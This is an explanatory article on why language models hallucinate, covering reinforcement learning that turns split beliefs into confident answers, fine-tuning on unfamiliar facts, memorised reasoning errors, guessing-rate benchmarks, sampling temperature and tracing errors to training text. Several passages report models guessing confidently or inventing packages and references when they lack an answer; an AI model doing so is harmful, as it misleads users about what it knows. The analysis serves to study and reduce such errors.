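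Such a reward also changes the probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model matches a 60–40 split in its training text. Now take many questions with two candidate answers, where the model's favourite is right six times in ten. If it gives its favourite with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

This is highest at q = 1, when the model gives its favourite every time. The model is still right on only 60% of these questions, but its probabilities now indicate near certainty, and its answer no longer varies when someone repeats a question. Reinforcement learning could therefore turn a conflict in the training text into a consistent and confident answer, although real training may stop well before q reaches 1.

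In 2023, OpenAI measured the average gap between the probability GPT-4 assigned to its answers and how often they were correct. The gap grew from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 points after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the result.

GPT-4 is now many generations old. The 2026 experiments are more recent, but they measured whether models decline at the right times, not the probabilities they assign. All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Either the models were overconfident or they didn't follow the scoring rule very well.

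### Familiar names and the default refusal

Assistants decline some questions, so some process inside the model must affect whether it answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and worked out how features strengthen or suppress one another.

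The researchers found that the model refuses to answer by default. A question activates features associated with being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because the familiar name suppresses the refusal. Nothing suppresses it for Michael Batkin, an invented person, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

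The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model gave a plausible answer even though it could not recall one of his papers.

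This account may also explain why a model answers confidently when its training text conflicts. Two documents can disagree about a person's birth year only if both mention the person, so conflicts should mostly concern names that the model has seen several times. The familiar name would then suppress the refusal even though the model is split between two years. The studies described here did not test this prediction, and the original study traced only a few prompts in one older model.

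### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Post-training can also make a model worse at recalling facts it learned in pretraining. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with sample answers. Some of these answers may contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half.

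For comparison, they fine-tuned four more versions. In each, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen. The table shows accuracy on that attribute for the test group.

| Attribute with unfamiliar facts | Accuracy after familiar facts | Accuracy after unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
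| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by more than half in every case, although the new facts contradicted nothing the model had learned. Accuracy on questions about real people, places and works also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts and found the same pattern.

The mix of familiar and new facts mattered more than the number of new ones. When all the examples about an attribute were unfamiliar, even a few did serious harm. Keeping some familiar examples of the same attribute made the decline more gradual.

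Dang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to changes in the transformer's attention. After training on unfamiliar people, the models paid less attention to the name in the question when they produced the answer. A name the model has never seen doesn't help it predict the birth year, so training presumably makes it rely more on the rest of the question. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell much less when the researchers constrained the attention components' output to stay close to the original. This makes attention a likely cause, though for some other questions attention to names fell even further under the constraint.

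If the model relies on the wording around the name, the damage should spread to questions with similar wording. It did. Dang and colleagues trained models on unfamiliar facts with one kind of reasoning question, such as whether a person's birth year is odd, and tested them on variants:

- On the same kind of question, accuracy fell by 25.6%.
- On questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, it fell by 16.6%.
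- On questions with the same meaning but different wording, it fell by only 6.7%.

The models probably still had the facts in their parameters but had become worse at using a person's name to retrieve them. When the last 20% of the fine-tuning examples were familiar ones, accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts. Those examples were about different people from those in the test, so they couldn't have retaught the missing answers.

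The study measured accuracy, not how assertively the models answered. But every training example paired a question with a bare answer, including those about people the model had never seen. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that when fine-tuned models get questions they don't know the answer to, their responses resemble those given to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. If the examples always state an answer, the model learns to state one too.

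### How a model memorises its own hallucinations

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model falsehoods that it generated itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before their final answer, and the reward often depends only on that answer. Any false statement in the reasoning then gets the same reward as the rest of the response.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the highest mountain. The model writes that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, then rejects the idea and correctly answers "Mount Everest". Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the statement about Arizona.

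Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of 3,609 questions, one about articles and short books and the other about general trivia. For each question, another model extracted a false statement, or hallucination, from the reasoning behind a correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal then wrote a multiple-choice question with the hallucination and three other wrong answers as options. They measured how often the six models chose the hallucination before and after the training step that rewarded it.

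The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For hallucinations about questions not in the training set, it rose by only 0.17 points, so a general shift in the model's confidence can't explain the difference. The effect appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions.

The models memorised a hallucination about as strongly when they later rejected it in the same reasoning as when they left it uncorrected.

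The effect was usually stronger on harder questions. The training method, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65. If six in eight are right, each correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare correct answer much more strongly, along with any falsehoods in its reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this as a possible explanation but didn't test it separately.

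In another version of the test, "None of the above" replaced one of the other wrong answers and was the correct choice. Rewarding models for a hallucination made them less likely to reject it by choosing this option, by 7.23 points on average. For the largest Qwen model, the rate fell from 41.6% to 24.0% on questions about articles and books.

A multiple-choice test can exaggerate the problem, because a model that picks a falsehood from a list of wrong answers might never produce it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, but they also found that the probability of generating the rewarded falsehoods rose sharply after the training step and stayed higher.

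This complicates the contradictory-data explanation. A model can learn a true fact from accurate web pages and then a competing falsehood from its own reasoning. The result would look like an intra-memory conflict, even though no two web pages contradicted each other.

### Wrong answers that survive a second attempt

Asking a model the same question twice doesn't expose all of its hallucinations. In the consistency test by Kalai and colleagues, between 9% and 20% of all questions still got a wrong answer after the model had judged that two separate attempts agreed. This was about a third of the original error rate for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. If every hallucination were a blind guess, asking twice would expose nearly all of them, because two random guesses at a birthday agree less than 0.3% of the time.

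These errors, which don't fit random guessing, could come from a mistake repeated consistently in the training text, a common association that outweighs a rarer truth, or a hallucination that the model memorised during post-training. In each case, the model can give a wrong answer a high probability. A penalty for guessing would do little to prevent such errors, because such a confident model would still answer even if it followed the scoring rule perfectly.

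However, two matching answers are only weak evidence that a model is highly certain. If the singer was born in 1951 and a model gives 1953 a probability of 0.4, two samples will both be 1953 16% of the time. Some of the surviving errors may therefore come from a split between two answers. The same model also checked whether its answers agreed, and it may have counted some different answers as matching.

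### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, among them law, health and software engineering. The net score adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer, with no penalty for declining. A separate figure, the *hallucination rate*, covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

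hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

A rate of 92% therefore means that when the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 92% of the time, not that 92% of all its answers are wrong.

At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The following results are from the launch and the year after. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

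| Model | Questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Revised | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Revised | 4% |

The two GPT figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. The rest are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, which imply that, of the 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to about 12.

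Knowing a lot and declining to answer when unsure are separate abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and the highest net score, but it still guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of only 8%.

Contradictions in the training text are unlikely to explain differences this large. The companies don't publish their full training data, but they presumably all use much of the same public web, including its contradictions. GPT-6 Astra's rate was also 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, with no loss of accuracy. Changes in post-training are a more natural explanation for that drop than web pages suddenly becoming more consistent, although the new model's pretraining may have changed too.

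The benchmark can't show why a model lacked the right answer. It counts a false date copied from a web page and a date that appears nowhere in the training text as the same kind of error. The rates also cover different questions for each model, because a more accurate model fails mainly on the hardest ones. When a model declines to answer, its reply doesn't show whether the training text contained two answers, one false answer or none.

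## What sampling temperature changes and what it does not

The causes described so far affect the scores that a model gives to possible answers. Temperature is applied afterwards, when software uses those scores to choose each token. Setting it to zero, which is common advice for anyone who wants factual answers, makes a model's answers more repeatable, but whether they are true depends on what the model has learned.

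### How temperature reshapes the probabilities

If token i has the score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Sampling at temperature T is the same as raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

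Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by 0.46 gives the probabilities at temperature 0.5.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Wrong if A is true | Wrong if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 22% | 80% |
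| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 53% | 67% |

Greedy decoding removes the error if A is true, but raises the error rate from 70% to 100% if B is true. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't make a true answer more likely than a false one that the model ranks higher. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* raises this concern about medicine, where a low temperature may favour the most likely diagnosis and leave out rarer ones.

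Surveys disagree about whether random sampling or greedy decoding causes more hallucinations. If the model is calibrated, greedy decoding gives fewer wrong answers on average. Over many questions with the probabilities above, A would be true 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Greedy decoding would be wrong on 40% of them, sampling at temperature 1 on 54%, and sampling at temperature 2 on 60%. Sampling can do better on questions where the model's top answer is usually false, such as those about popular misconceptions.

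Lowering the temperature can also make a false answer more likely, because temperature acts on tokens and one answer can have several wordings. Suppose that a model gives a true answer in two wordings that start differently, with a probability of 0.3 each, and a false answer in one wording with a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding produces the false answer every time, although the true answer has a total probability of 0.6.

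Sampling temperature does not change the model's parameters or scores. Moslonka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that OpenAI's interface and the widely used vLLM software typically report token probabilities as if the temperature were 1, regardless of the temperature used to generate the text. A model can therefore give the same answer in all of 100 runs at temperature zero while the software reports a probability of 0.6 for it. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) decline to treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination because a lower setting reduces variation between runs but can't repair missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the parameters.

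### Flat, peaked and divided probabilities

The effect of temperature depends on how the model distributes probability among possible answers. If someone's birthday is missing from the training data and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, those probabilities stay equal at every temperature. Greedy decoding makes the model repeat one date, which is almost certainly wrong.

At the other extreme, a model may have learned a consistent error so well that it gives the falsehood a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 raises that probability to 1, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it only to 0.88, so the model usually gives the wrong answer at either setting.

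The effect is larger when a model is divided between a few answers, as it can be after training on contradictory data. High temperatures can then also add answers that the training text never contained. Suppose a model writes years one digit at a time, and its training documents disagree on whether the singer was born in 1951 or 1953. After "195", it gives "1" a probability of 0.596, "3" a probability of 0.396, and each of the other eight digits 0.001. At temperature 1, 0.8% of its answers name a year that no document gives. This rises to 15% at temperature 2 and almost never happens at 0.5. Contradictory data and a high temperature can therefore produce fabrications together, although matching the frequencies in the training data would produce only 1951 and 1953.

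### How one sampled token can mislead a long answer

A short answer may depend on one uncertain token, but an essay contains hundreds. Suppose that at each of 100 positions, a model gives a probability of 0.99 to a harmless token and 0.01 to a token that starts a false statement. At temperature 1, the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At temperature 0.5, the chance at each position falls to about 0.0001, and the chance for the whole text falls to 1%. At temperature 2, at least one false statement is almost certain.

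These figures exaggerate the risk in real text, where improbable tokens are mostly harmless, such as an unusual adjective. The positions also aren't independent. Freeman and colleagues similarly calculate that a list of ten items, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. They warn that errors in LLM output cluster, because one early mistake can spoil everything that relies on it.

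Snowballing happens when a model builds on its own mistake. Suppose it is describing a lighthouse and samples "burned" where "became" was more probable. The sentence now needs a date and a cause for the fire, and the next paragraph may need a reconstruction. Each of these can be a highly probable continuation given the fire, so even greedy decoding from that point on would elaborate on the mistake.

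However, the first mistake doesn't have to come from random sampling. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held conversations with models about research papers and checked whether incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later ones. At temperature zero, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256 incorrect references. GPT-5.2, whose temperature users can't change, repeated 34 of 166. A false reference that was the model's most probable choice can mislead the rest of the conversation as easily as one sampled by chance.

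### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Developers can keep some randomness and still exclude the least likely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, top-p sampling with a p of 0.9 keeps A and B and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. It drops C even if C is the true answer. In the 100-token example, a p of 0.95 removes the 1% token at every position, which prevents every false start.

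Top-p is therefore good at preventing errors from sampling very unlikely tokens, but it does little about errors from contradictory or missing training data. It usually doesn't remove a false answer with a probability of 0.3. For the unknown birthday, a p of 0.95 still leaves 347 of the 365 dates.

At temperature 1, a cut-off often removes little probability. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from the model Mistral Small 3.1 and found that, at the median position, the tokens outside the top ten had a combined probability below 0.0001. The cut-off matters more at the few uncertain positions and at high temperatures. Software usually applies the temperature first, so a higher setting also lets more tokens through a top-p filter. At temperature 2, A and B add up to only 0.81, so a p of 0.9 no longer excludes C.

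### Measured error rates at different temperatures

In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that random sampling produced less factual text than greedy decoding. That result probably contributed to the advice to set the temperature to zero, but the models they tested predate the current generation of assistants. More recent tests have mostly found that temperature has small effects.

Fan and colleagues tested models without web search on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and asked two follow-up questions after each. The models had to cite sources. In the first three subjects, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't fully support it. In programming, a whole response counted as a hallucination if it used a package or function that didn't exist.

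Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to contradictory data in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and told models to state every answer they knew. A response failed if it omitted both documented answers or included an incorrect one.

| Model | Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
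|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Hallucination rate, Fan and colleagues | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hallucination rate, Fan and colleagues | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Failed responses, Pan and colleagues | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Failed responses, Pan and colleagues | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Failed responses, Pan and colleagues | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Failed responses, Pan and colleagues | 30.4% | 29.5% |

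None of the differences exceeds 1.4 percentage points, and they don't all go in the same direction. GLM-4.7's rate at a temperature of 0.6 was 77.2%. Its results for individual subjects varied more, but without a clear trend. On legal questions, for example, the rate was 67.7% at 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1.

Temperature could have an effect on conflicts that these figures don't show. Pan and colleagues counted a response that gave either documented answer alone as partly right, so a model could switch from 26 August to 27 August without changing its failure rate. The share of responses that gave both answers changed by at most 0.46 points.

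Fan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which tested models on clinical prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. Setting the temperature to zero didn't significantly reduce the hallucinations. If a prompt makes a false continuation the most probable one, greedy decoding can't avoid it.

### Rewriting documents and answering from them

Other experiments supplied a text and counted departures from it. These are errors of faithfulness, but temperature acts on them through the same arithmetic.

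Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements. They automatically checked the results for added technologies, missing content and altered job titles. They ran the experiment with and without safeguards, which included explicit instructions to the model and software that undid some of its errors.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no safeguards | Errors per résumé, safeguards |
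|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

At higher temperatures, errors became somewhat less common without safeguards but doubled with them, from three at temperature 0 to six at temperature 1. Neither trend is reliable, because the second is based on so few errors and the results without safeguards varied so much between résumés that their standard deviations exceeded their averages.

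Still, both trends are what we would expect from the three-answer example. Without safeguards, most errors were cloud services that the candidate had never used. These often matched the advertisement, so the false word may often have been the most probable one. Explicit instructions presumably made a faithful rewrite more probable, and random sampling could then only add errors. For instance, at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0, the model wrote that a bank analyst had used vector databases between 2017 and 2019, before they were common.

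In a much larger experiment, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The models answered questions about supplied documents, including trick questions about people and things the documents never mention. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but one of the higher temperatures gave the lowest rate of invented answers to trick questions in 53% of them.

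Roig concludes that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models. The 53% figure doesn't support this, because it compares three higher settings with a single low one. If temperature made no difference and all four results were equally noisy, one of the three higher settings would come out best about 75% of the time. In one case where Roig gives individual rates, DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers to 7.7% of trick questions at temperature 0 and 9.8% at temperature 1.

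The effects of temperature were also small compared with the differences between models. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst model was more than 70 points.

*Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest rise in hallucination scores with temperature. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B described molecules from their chemical formulas, written as strings of characters, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. However, the score measured how well each description agreed with one written by another model, MolT5. A correct detail that MolT5 had left out could therefore count against Llama, and more varied descriptions might agree less often even if they contained no more errors.

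### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree about temperature partly because of how they measure hallucination. Comparing answers with a single reference text penalises variety, which a higher temperature increases almost by definition. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.2, fewer questions had sampled answers that all meant the same thing. But replacing one wrong answer with a different wrong answer leaves the error rate unchanged.

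The tasks differ too. Fan and colleagues deliberately asked about details that rarely appear in training text. For many of these details, a model probably either never learned the answer or gives a false one a high probability, so it answers wrongly at any temperature. Chance can have more effect on a description of a molecule, because the model can mention dozens of properties in many ways.

The results don't consistently show that answer length matters, although the reasons given above suggest it should. GLM-4.7 wrote long answers with citations, yet its hallucination rate hardly changed with temperature. The model also reasons before it answers, which may let it correct an unlucky token, but Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

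The effect of temperature probably also depends on how strongly post-training has concentrated the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning can turn a 60–40 split into near certainty, which leaves few alternatives to sample. This could explain why temperature seems to matter less for recent assistants than it did for models in 2022. That explanation remains a guess, because none of these experiments compared a base model with its post-trained version at several temperatures.

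Gains and losses can also cancel out. If the model's most likely answer is true for 100 questions and false for another 100, greedy decoding can remove errors from the first group and add as many to the second. The overall error rate would stay the same even though many individual answers changed.

Finally, nearly all these measurements stop at a temperature of 1. They say little about what would happen at 1.5 or 2.

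### When the text falls apart

A higher temperature makes a model choose more evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary (Sun and Zhang, 2026, *From Model Choice to Model Belief*). At very high temperatures, the model therefore stops producing sentences.

The vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, so even tiny probabilities can add up. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9999 and the remaining 0.0001 is spread evenly over 100,000 others. At temperature 1, the model picks one of the others once in 10,000 tokens. At 1.5 it does so 9% of the time, and at 2, 76% of the time. An even spread is the worst case, so real models should pick unlikely tokens somewhat less often. Top-k sampling also prevents most of these picks. If the model sampled from only the 20 most likely tokens, the chance at temperature 2 would be 0.06%.

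The gibberish that a model produces at very high temperatures is easy to recognise and isn't a hallucination, because it isn't plausible. A fluent falsehood, such as a wrong year in a well-formed sentence, usually consists of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. As the temperature rises, tokens almost as likely as the top one gain probability before the thousands of unrelated tokens have much combined probability. The errors that temperature causes are therefore likely to be plausible before they become absurd.

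Very low temperatures can cause a different failure, in which the model repeats itself endlessly. Roig found that this happened up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. It was rare with documents of 32,000 tokens but was a serious problem for some models at 128,000 and 200,000. Google also warns, in Gemini 3 guidance that Fan and colleagues quote, that temperatures below 1 may cause looping or worse performance.

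### Which models still have a temperature setting

Many leading models no longer let users choose a temperature. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the temperature of Anthropic's June 2026 model must be 1 or left unset. Top-p must be at least 0.99, so it has almost no effect, and top-k isn't available. The later Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p, according to the software company LiteLLM. Fan and colleagues couldn't change the temperature of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models either. Gemini 3 has the setting, but Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.

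Users can still choose any temperature for open-weight models by running them with their own software. Pan and colleagues followed the recommended settings, in which the temperature isn't especially low. They used a temperature of 1 for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for OLMo, with a top-p of 0.95 for all of these except GPT-OSS.

Some services accept a temperature setting but don't apply it. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models. Someone who requests temperature 0 from Sonnet 5 and gets three different birthdays could easily conclude that greedy decoding doesn't make answers consistent, when the model was actually sampling at random. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for the models they reached through an online service, including Sonnet 5, so the setting may have had no effect on that model. Their comparison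 of temperatures 0 and 1 isn't affected, because it used only open-weight models.

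## Tracing wrong answers back to the training text

Suppose a lighthouse opened in 1874 and a model gives the year as 1847. The model's probabilities can show how likely it was to give 1847, but not where that year came from. If the training text is public, anyone can search it for both years. The search could find only 1874, only 1847, both or neither, and each result suggests a different cause.

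| | Some document gives 1847 | No document gives 1847 |
|---|---|---|
| Some document gives 1874 | The text contradicts itself | The model failed to recall or use the right answer |
| No document gives 1874 | The text is wrong and nothing contradicts it | The model filled a gap |

If contradictory data is a major cause of hallucination, many wrong answers should fall into the top left cell. This is hard to test because few developers publish their training text, and a document can contain the words of an answer without stating it.

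### The three error classes of HALoGEN

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt so far. They gave 10,923 prompts from nine tasks to 14 models, most from 2023 and 2024. They split about 150,000 responses into separate claims and checked each one automatically, for example against the official index of Python packages. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% to 86%, depending on the task.

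They then searched pretraining corpora for the sources of some of these errors, using an index of large public datasets called WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"). They sorted the errors into three classes:

- *Type A*: the correct fact was in the data.
- *Type B*: an incorrect fact was in the data, or a fact that misleads when taken out of context.
- *Type C*: neither was in the data.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which news articles say Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites claim he was born in Kenya. The contradictory-data explanation predicts this overlap between the two types.

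They traced errors from five tasks and used a different test for each, so the classes don't mean quite the same thing throughout.

### Invented software packages

A model that writes a Python program sometimes imports a package that doesn't exist. Ravichander and colleagues collected the names of such packages from eight models and searched for them in a corpus.

| Model | Corpus searched | Names found |
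|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

They count the names they found as Type B errors, but the documents containing those names could be accurate, and the model may have used a name where it didn't work. They read matching documents for five names per model and found that some names belonged to a file in the programmer's own project, and others to a function inside a real package, a discontinued package or a program in another language.

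Some of the names probably weren't errors. The examples include "rest_framework" and "win32com", which are the correct names to import, although the index lists the packages under different names. Others, such as "your_module" and "external_library", look like placeholders for the user to replace.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found the same problem in earlier versions of that study, which listed package names that five recent models all invented. Of the 121 Python names in the original data, 26 came only from correct import statements. Names that work in real programs appear in public code, so including them overstates how many invented names come from the training text. The range of 38% to 72% is therefore probably too high.

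The 2026 models still invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and after the corrections, all five had 104 invented names in common. Churilov suggests that several companies may train on the same tutorials and forum posts, which refer to packages by informal names. The models could also have extended the same naming conventions independently. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a registered package, which fits either explanation. A corpus search might show which explanation is right, but comparing the models can't.

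### Impossible meetings and senators' colleges

Another task used questions about the "famous meeting" between two people whose lifetimes didn't overlap. Falcon 40B, for example, wrote that Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani met as writers for a television show.

Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and searched for documents that mentioned both people. They counted every such document as a possible source of the error, even if it was only a long list of famous names. The two names still rarely appeared together, so most of these meetings seem to be fabrications prompted by the false premise in the question.

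For these meetings, an error counted as Type A if the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death, each in a document that also named the person. A model could then have worked out that they never met, but only by combining several facts. The correct fact was therefore "in the data" in a much weaker sense than if a document had stated it.

The third task asked whether a senator from a given state had ever attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but when asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, Mixtral 8x7B answered yes and named John Breckinridge. The researchers took 500 wrong answers from each of six models and looked up where the senators had studied. The correct college was commonly in the corpus, so missing facts can't explain most of these errors.

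However, the prompt called for a yes or no first, and then a name if the answer was yes, rather than where anyone had studied. A model that starts with "yes" has to name somebody, so a mistaken "yes" can snowball into a false answer. The same model might well give Breckinridge's real college if asked directly. Many models similarly got the scientist questions by Hu and colleagues wrong even though they had learned the relevant facts.

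In the other two tasks, the models summarised or simplified a supplied text, so their errors were faithfulness errors. Of 100 errors in summaries by the better models, 83 came from misreading the supplied text and 17 from adding something to it. In the simplified texts, 65% of the added terms that the researchers could check occurred somewhere in the pretraining data. This is weak evidence that the additions came from that data, because a term can occur in any context. The researchers applied a stricter test to OLMo's summaries, reading ten relevant documents for each added fact, and found no support for any of the facts.

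### Errors with both answers in the data

The discussion of these results doesn't include the number of errors that were both Type A and Type B. For packages, the researchers searched only for the invented name, not for the package the model should have used. For meetings, they searched for names and dates, not for statements that a meeting did or didn't take place. They searched for both a correct and an incorrect statement of the same fact only in the senator task.

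Even the senator test was more likely to find the correct statement than a false one. One Wikipedia article with the right college was enough for Type A, while Type B required a document in a sample of ten to support the wrong college. If 5% of the documents that mention both the senator and the wrong college state the falsehood, a sample of ten would miss it about 60% of the time.

A count would also need a comparison with correct answers. Suppose a search finds conflicting documents for 40 of 100 wrong answers. If it also finds them for 40 of 100 right answers, conflict doesn't predict errors, so the count doesn't support the contradictory-data explanation. This is quite possible, since web pages often disagree even about unambiguous questions. Ravichander and colleagues traced only errors, so their results can't show whether conflicts make errors more likely.

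### Corrected errors in laws and standards

Official corrections give both the wrong text and its replacement, which makes it easier to look for both versions of a fact. For example, the French version of one European Union directive required records to be kept for "at least one year" when it should have read two years. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for such errors in public datasets.

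In a dataset of EU law, 95.5% of the 2,082 errors that the search could check still appeared in their original form. Gracia found no official corrections in the files checked, so nothing in this dataset seems to contradict the errors. The results for internet standards were similar. In a sample of web pages, 60 known errors appeared in pages that a crawler had collected more than a month after someone reported the mistake. The corrected wording also appeared in a page collected after the report for only 2 of the 60. But the sample covered less than 1% of the English part of the web dataset, so the corrections may well be elsewhere in the dataset.

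Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about corrected laws, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the erroneous version, 70 matched the corrected one and 168 matched neither. If the models had mainly been alternating between the two versions, most answers should have matched one of them. The large number that matched neither suggests that the models often hadn't learned the provision at all, although some of these answers may only have been vague.

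When given both versions side by side, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. Once labels showed which passage was the correction and when it was published, these four chose the correction in 99% to 100% of cases. They could use information about which version applied, but apparently hadn't learned it in training. The test can't show whether their training data contained both versions or neither.

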